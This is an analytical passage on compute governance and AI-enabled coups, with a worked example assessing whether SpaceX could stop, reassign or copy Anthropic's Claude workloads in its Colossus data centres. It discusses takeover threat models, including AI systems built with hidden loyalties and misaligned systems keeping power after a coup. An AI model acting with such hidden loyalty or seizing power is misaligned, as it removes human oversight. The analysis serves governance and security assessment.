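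European governments are worried about their exposure to an American kill switch. The newspaper Dawn reports that a think tank rated 16 of 28 countries at high risk and only Austria at lower risk. It adds that American companies might have to stop maintenance, which would take effect much more slowly than a cutoff. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, quotes a European Commission vice-president who wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Taken literally, this is impossible, because someone must run each layer and could shut it off. Using a European provider could remove an American veto, but that provider would then have its own. Chavez argues that Washington can't promise never to cut allies off, but can set clear rules for when it would.

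### Whether to spread vetoes widely

Commandeering matters most to someone who wants to seize political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated military could give the attacker control of its forces, whereas most other attacks only disable them.

Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In a report, Forethought warns that AI systems that surpass human experts could replace these people. A head of state could then order AI systems to put personal instructions above the law, or a company executive could build systems with a hidden loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. Forethought says this would take AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. It estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if the systems need no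 more computation than a human brain.

Control of compute matters because running many copies of a model takes a great many chips. Forethought warns that giving many people access to the same model may not be enough if only a few have the compute to get the best results from it. Senior managers may also be able to direct more compute to their own projects.

Its remedies include giving more than one party a veto. Contracts could let both a government and an AI company block especially dangerous projects, and different companies could handle different stages of the work. Forethought also warns that a single national AI project would create a single point of failure, but accepts that one could reduce racing and improve security. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a forum post, extends the approach to electricity through emergency power cuts and mandatory physical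 shutdown mechanisms.

One critic questioned the report's priorities in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that announced it. Suppose a takeover by a few people would destroy 10% of the future's value, and a takeover by AI would destroy all of it. A human coup that prevented an AI takeover would then reduce the expected loss if the chance of an AI takeover without the coup was above 10%.

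The reply was that a coup wouldn't be equally likely to replace every possible outcome. Its leaders would have to trust AI systems with power while most people opposed them, which would make it easy for misaligned systems to keep that power. Coups in which the AI systems did hand over power would therefore mostly happen where an AI takeover was already unlikely. This weakens the critic's argument considerably but doesn't settle the question, because the size of the effect is unknown. Both sides agreed that some safeguards against coups could increase the risk of an AI takeover, so people should judge each safeguard separately.

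Another commenter warned that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies as supervisors of AI companies. The same problem applies to vetoes, because adding more veto holders gives little protection if one person can choose or dismiss them all.

Anyone with a veto can also use it for blackmail, by demanding something in return for not stopping the cluster. So can anyone who steals the means to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that remote shutdown of chips would give a few chip-producing states leverage over everyone else, and that established AI firms or authoritarian governments could abuse central control. AI may also make disruption easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, reduced the number of people needed for targeted disruption.

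More vetoes also mean more accidental stops. If each of six necessary parties has a 2% chance of stopping a cluster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. If a second, fully independent cluster can carry the service, the chance that both stop at some point in the year is 1.3%. But a synchronous training run that needs both clusters depends on 12 parties, so its chance of a stop is 22%.

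Spreading control can also weaken oversight. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six AI systems used for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing, and found that fragmented ones escaped oversight because they were decentralized. If each company knows about only one layer, none of them may be able to tell what a cluster is doing.

Much of this conflict disappears if the vetoes apply only to particular actions. An AI developer could require several independent people to approve copying the weights, retraining the model without its safeguards, or giving one project a large share of the cluster. Ordinary work wouldn't need their approval, so one refusal would block a takeover without stopping the service. The companies that run the power and the network would still have vetoes, so the tenant would still need a second supplier for each.

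### Signs that control is gathering in fewer hands

An assessor who repeats the matrix every few months can look for these changes.

| Change | Effect on control | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| One company takes over more layers | "With others" becomes "alone" | Filings, leases and the operator table |
| A site replaces the grid with its own power plant | The grid operator loses its veto | Air permits and grid agreements |
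| The provider starts holding the tenant's keys | The provider can inspect and copy alone | Contracts and key-server settings |
| Chips stop working without a renewed license | The vendor can stop work alone | New laws and firmware documents |
| Software replaces the people who approve changes | Fewer people can refuse an order | Audit reports and former staff |
| Tenants lose alternative suppliers | More vetoes become leverage | Waiting times for large clusters |

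Most of these changes can have ordinary explanations. For example, developers often build their own power plants because a grid connection would take years. Several changes at the same site, all favoring the same company, are stronger evidence than any one of them.

Companies that share an investor or a crucial supplier may be less willing to refuse each other, or to refuse that investor. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, with NVIDIA on both sides of the trade. The deal doesn't let NVIDIA run either company's machines, so no entry in the matrix changes.

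An executive could move much of a company's compute to a private project without buying a building, changing a contract or dismissing a supplier, so the most important change might leave no public record. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what purpose and with how much compute.

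## Worked example: Anthropic's workloads in SpaceX's Colossus data centers

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting GPUs from SpaceX to run its Claude models. SpaceX had acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier that year, so it also develops a competing model, Grok, partly in the same data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. Both companies have described the deal in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so an assessor has more information about it than about most private cloud contracts.

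An assessor can mark each finding as documented, inferred or unknown. A documented finding comes from a company's filing or public statement. An inferred finding follows from documented facts or depends on news reports with unnamed sources. An unknown is something the evidence below does not settle, though a contract, permit or court record may.

### How the deal grew

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets the two companies' descriptions side by side. The table adds a passage from SpaceX's first public filing, reproduced by Willison (2026), and a report on a draft of Anthropic's filing.

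| Date and origin | Capacity and price | Right to end the deal | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, Anthropic's announcement | All of Colossus 1: more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs; no price | None given | Documented |
| May 20, SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, across Colossus 1 and 2 | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Documented |
| June 12, SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs at the same monthly price | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the first three months | Documented |
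| September 30, report on Anthropic's draft | Up to $84.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice | Inferred |
| October 26, Anthropic's filing | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029; about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December | Either side, on 90 days' notice after periods ending in January and March 2027 | Documented |

The September figure comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters reporting. If the figure is right, the ceiling rose by $36 billion in less than a month.

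The number of GPUs that $3.1 billion a month pays for is unknown. At the June price of about $3,850 per GPU per month, it would be roughly 800,000. If the capacity added since June costs what SpaceX charges Google, about $8,360 per GPU per month, the total would be nearer 550,000. Both estimates assume that SpaceX didn't change the price of the first 325,000 GPUs.

The terms seem unchanged since then. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), a November 10 news item, gives the same total, monthly price and notice period. Anthropic amended its filing again on November 17, so an assessor should compare the SpaceX paragraph in Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* with the October text before relying on the dates.

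### Three accounts of the right to end it

Musk gave the broadest account of SpaceX's rights. In a reply on X, he claimed that SpaceX had the right to take its machines back if Anthropic's models did things "that harm humanity" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Whether Anthropic agreed to this is unknown. The press release didn't mention it, and no published term confirms it.

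In its June prospectus, SpaceX said either company could end the deal without giving a reason, on 90 days' notice given once three months had passed, so the deal could have ended by early November 2026. On May 28, Musk had described it as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter," which could mean a minimum of 270 days. He may have counted the notice period twice, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. The prospectus is better evidence because SpaceX is legally liable for errors in it.

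Anthropic's October filing has the same 90-day clause, but neither side can use it until a set period ends, in January 2027 for the first agreement and March 2027 for the second. Anthropic gave only the months, so the earliest possible end date falls between April 1 and May 1, 2027 for the first agreement, and between May 30 and June 29, 2027 for the second.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A "non-cancelable" period usually prevents either side from ending the contract without cause, but a separate clause, common in public cloud terms, may still allow suspension or termination for misuse. If the SpaceX agreements contain such a clause, Musk may have been loosely describing it, and SpaceX could suspend or terminate service well before January. If the agreements instead resemble CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, misuse would entitle SpaceX only to compensation.

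The wording of such a clause would matter less if one person decided when to use it. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind. His estimate is an opinion about Musk and doesn't show what the agreements allow.

An assessor can't settle the question by reading SpaceX's exhibits, because the company argued that it didn't have to file the agreements. SEC rules require a company to file even a routine contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. On June 1, SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC's staff that the company wasn't dependent on these agreements, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The staff had asked before the agreements grew to $3.1 billion a month and the exit dates moved to 2027, so the reply is weak support for keeping the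 current versions private.

### Who operates each layer

SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A#2* that it owns and operates Colossus 1 and 2, which together provide about 1.0 gigawatt. This fills in several rows of the operator table.

| Layer | Operator | Mark | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model software | Anthropic | Inferred | Whether SpaceX's engineers help to run it |
| Job scheduler | – | Unknown | Either company could run it |
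| Control plane and storage | SpaceX | Inferred | Whether Anthropic manages part of the storage |
| Server administration | – | Unknown | Who holds the passwords and reaches the management controllers |
| Chips | SpaceX | Documented for the clusters as a whole | Whether a finance company owns some of the chips |
| Firmware | NVIDIA signs it for the GPUs; SpaceX probably installs it | Inferred | Which suppliers can connect remotely |
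| Building | SpaceX | Documented | Which contractors have keys |
| Power | SpaceX inside the site, with outside suppliers of electricity and gas | Inferred | How much each source supplies |
| Network | SpaceX inside the site, carriers outside | Inferred | Which carriers, and who owns them |

The control-plane row is an inference from what SpaceX sells. SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements." Its revised filing, as quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, lists processors, networking and "exabyte-scale storage" along with the GPUs. A company that supplies all of these normally runs the software that manages them. But a large AI developer may ask for bare metal and install nearly all the software itself, so the contract's name doesn't show who administers the servers.

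Anthropic's legal counterparty is a subsidiary, SpaceX.AI LLC. Searches of permits, court records and job advertisements should include that name as well as xAI's.

### What each party can do

The matrix below uses the same terms as the general one. SpaceX has one row because it is both the facility operator and the cloud provider.

| Party | Stop | Inspect | Reassign | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
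| Electricity and gas suppliers | With others (inferred) | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| SpaceX | Alone (inferred) | Unknown | Alone (inferred) | Unknown |
| NVIDIA | With others (inferred) | With others (inferred) | With others (inferred) | With others (inferred) |
| Carriers | With others (inferred) | Not at all, if Anthropic encrypts its traffic | Not at all | Not at all, if Anthropic encrypts its traffic |
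| Anthropic | Alone (inferred) | Alone (inferred) | Alone, among its own jobs (inferred) | Alone (inferred) |

The safest inference in the table is that SpaceX can stop Anthropic's workloads. SpaceX runs both the building and the machines, so it can do this without a landlord's permission or a password that Anthropic controls. The September 3 outage in Memphis, which affected SpaceX's compute partners, is consistent with this inference.

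Besides stopping Anthropic's workloads in Colossus, SpaceX can use the hardware for other jobs. It could restart the servers with its own software, or have technicians replace the drives if Anthropic had locked it out of the management controllers. It could then use the same GPUs for Grok or another customer.

Commandeering Claude itself would require a readable copy of the weights. To serve users from these sites, Anthropic has to load the weights into GPU memory there, so they are at least temporarily inside SpaceX's buildings. It is unknown whether Anthropic also keeps them in SpaceX's storage. A 2-terabyte model would take up two millionths of a one-exabyte storage system, so a copy there would be easy to overlook.

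It is also unknown whether Anthropic uses confidential computing, which shields a workload's memory from the host. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists NVIDIA H100, H200 and GB200 chips at Colossus 1. The H100 and H200 support confidential computing when paired with a suitable Intel or AMD processor. The GB200 combines its GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace processor, so protection that depends on Intel or AMD may be unavailable there, and Anthropic's use of confidential computing may vary across the site.

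Anthropic's assurance that it applied ASL-3 protections everywhere predates the SpaceX deal. The dispute over whether a cloud provider's executives count as "insiders" is especially relevant here because SpaceX's chief executive also runs a rival AI developer. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether its current policy covers SpaceX's staff and executives.

Even if the memory is fully protected, SpaceX could use power and traffic readings to record when demand for Claude rises and falls, which could be valuable to a competitor.

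### How the unknowns would change the verdict

| Unknown | Answer that limits SpaceX | Answer that gives it more control | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers the servers? | Only Anthropic has the passwords, so SpaceX has to cut the power or visit the racks | SpaceX can reset or reassign machines remotely within minutes | The agreements' technical exhibits, job advertisements |
| Is confidential computing on? | SpaceX needs help or a physical attack to read the memory | SpaceX may be able to inspect and copy the model alone | Anthropic's risk reports, attestation records |
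| Where are the weights stored? | Only encrypted files are on site, with the keys elsewhere | Readable files are in storage that SpaceX administers | Anthropic's security staff |
| Is there a reclaim clause? | SpaceX has to wait for the notice dates | SpaceX can act quickly, perhaps on its own judgment of "harm" | The agreements |
| What runs there? | Copies of a service that also runs elsewhere | The only cluster large enough for a particular training run | Anthropic's filings and engineers |

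The second and third answers would show whether SpaceX can take over the model or only the machines. Until both are known, a cautious assessor should assume that SpaceX may be able to copy Claude, without claiming that it has done so or would try.

None of the answers would remove SpaceX's veto, but the last one affects how much damage a cutoff would do. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic uses the capacity mainly for inference. If so, a sudden stop would destroy little work, and Anthropic could send requests to other suppliers' machines until those machines were full. Users might then face slower answers or tighter limits rather than a complete outage.

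### Turbines, batteries and the links between sites

Gas turbines supply part of Colossus 2's power, so anyone who can restrict them has some control over the site. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has challenged turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis, alleging that xAI ran them without the air permits federal law requires. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can order a company to stop using equipment and fine it for each day of violation. An assessor should mark the current state of the case as unknown until they have confirmed it on the court's docket, and check separately whether Mississippi has issued permits for the turbines.

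A court order against the turbines might not stop Anthropic's work, because the site may have enough grid power to keep some machines running. SpaceX would choose which ones. SpaceX said in its May filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, so a power shortage could force it to choose between its own model and Anthropic, its largest customer. The agreements may set an order of priority, which an assessor should ask to see.

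SpaceX also told investors that it had completed the first gigawatt-scale installation of Megapacks, large batteries made by Tesla. Batteries of this kind typically last a few hours at full output. They could power the site during a grid fault or give Anthropic time to move requests elsewhere, but they couldn't replace the turbines if a court shut those down for months.

SpaceX had latency problems when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Aging network equipment and a mix of chip generations made the problems worse. Light travels 10 miles through fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so if the route was close to that length, the equipment was probably a bigger problem than the distance.

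These faults would matter much more to a training run spanning several sites than to a service in which each group of servers answers requests independently, so they may explain why Colossus 1 was worth more to SpaceX as a rental. SpaceX said it made the deal to earn money from unused capacity. Both explanations may be true, since an operator that can't use a site well for its own model will have capacity to spare. If the faults persist, SpaceX has less reason to take Colossus 1 back for training Grok, though it could still use the site for inference or rent it to someone else.

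### Whether SpaceX has leverage over Anthropic

A veto gives its holder leverage if the tenant can't last until it has moved its workloads and the holder can bear the loss for longer than the tenant can. Of the four numbers in this rule, the filings give only the notice period. On December 5, 2026, SpaceX can't properly end the first agreement for at least 117 days or the second for at least 176. Once the non-cancelable periods are over, both minimums fall to 90 days.

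It is harder to estimate how long Anthropic would need to move its workloads. SpaceX brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days, inside an existing factory, and the first at Colossus 2 in 91 days. It said the industry benchmark for building a 100-megawatt data center from scratch was two years. Anthropic would therefore struggle to replace several hundred megawatts within 90 days unless another supplier already had machines available.

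Suppose Anthropic needs 180 days to move and could manage for 30 days without the capacity. SpaceX would meet the first condition for leverage under the January agreement, because 117 + 30 is less than 180, but not yet under the March agreement, because the total there is 206. With 90 days' notice, SpaceX would meet it under both. If Anthropic could move in 120 days, SpaceX would have no leverage as long as it respected the notice period.

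Anthropic has other large suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion in total, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic could not move as easily as these figures suggest, since much of the money is for capacity that suppliers will deliver over many years. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months, which is plausible but an outsider's guess.

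Anthropic could lose business quickly while it looked for replacement compute. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound to its suppliers. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which give it flexibility but which it said cost significantly more than comparable multi-year supply.

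SpaceX depends on the deal too. It told investors in October that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue (about $5.03 billion), up from 19.5% in the second quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the customer is Anthropic. The identification is inferred, but Anthropic's short-term compute in the same quarter came to almost the same amount, $5.0 billion, which also suggests that SpaceX supplied most of that compute.

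Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue could rise further. It would be about 43% if Anthropic paid $3.1 billion a month, Google paid its full fee, and SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. SpaceX could probably survive losing Anthropic's payments for 30 days, but a long gap would be costly for its AI business, which made its first profit only in the third quarter.

The size of SpaceX's loss depends on how fast it could find new users. It told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. If so, a cutoff would do SpaceX little harm, which would strengthen its position against Anthropic. But SpaceX was arguing that it didn't depend on the contracts, so it had a reason to make finding new users sound easy.

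There is real demand for the machines. Cape Fear Advisors reported in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. That is more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay per GPU in June, though Google may be getting newer chips. Constantin put Reflection AI's deal at $150 million a month, or $6.3 billion in total. The newest sign of demand is Musk's statement that Google wants more SpaceX capacity, but he is the seller (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, November 28, 2026).

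SpaceX would need more than three further deals the size of Google's, or about 20 the size of Reflection's, to replace all of Anthropic's payments. It could probably find new users for part of the capacity within weeks. It is much less certain to find them for all of it at the same price, especially at Colossus 1, which has an older network and mixed chips. "Easily" is therefore a fair description of a partial cutoff, but it is doubtful for a complete one.

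Google supplies Anthropic with compute and also rents compute from SpaceX. If Anthropic lost its machines in Colossus, Google could take them over and sell Anthropic replacement capacity elsewhere. But if Google rents from SpaceX because it is short of compute, it may have little to spare in an emergency.

The same rule applies to a threat by Anthropic to leave. SpaceX would also have 90 days' notice, and its rocket launches and Starlink would still bring in money while it looked for new tenants. Anthropic would gain leverage only if SpaceX would run short of cash before it could fill the machines, and Anthropic could do without them for longer than SpaceX's cash would last. Anthropic is paying a premium because it needs capacity quickly, so SpaceX probably has the stronger position over a few weeks. Over a year, Anthropic's multi-year supply could give Anthropic the stronger position.

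For now, each side is most likely to use its leverage to bargain over price. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying the companies might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end. An assessor should repeat the calculation in January and March 2027, when each side can first give notice, using the number of GPUs SpaceX has delivered and the share of Claude's traffic Anthropic could send elsewhere by then.
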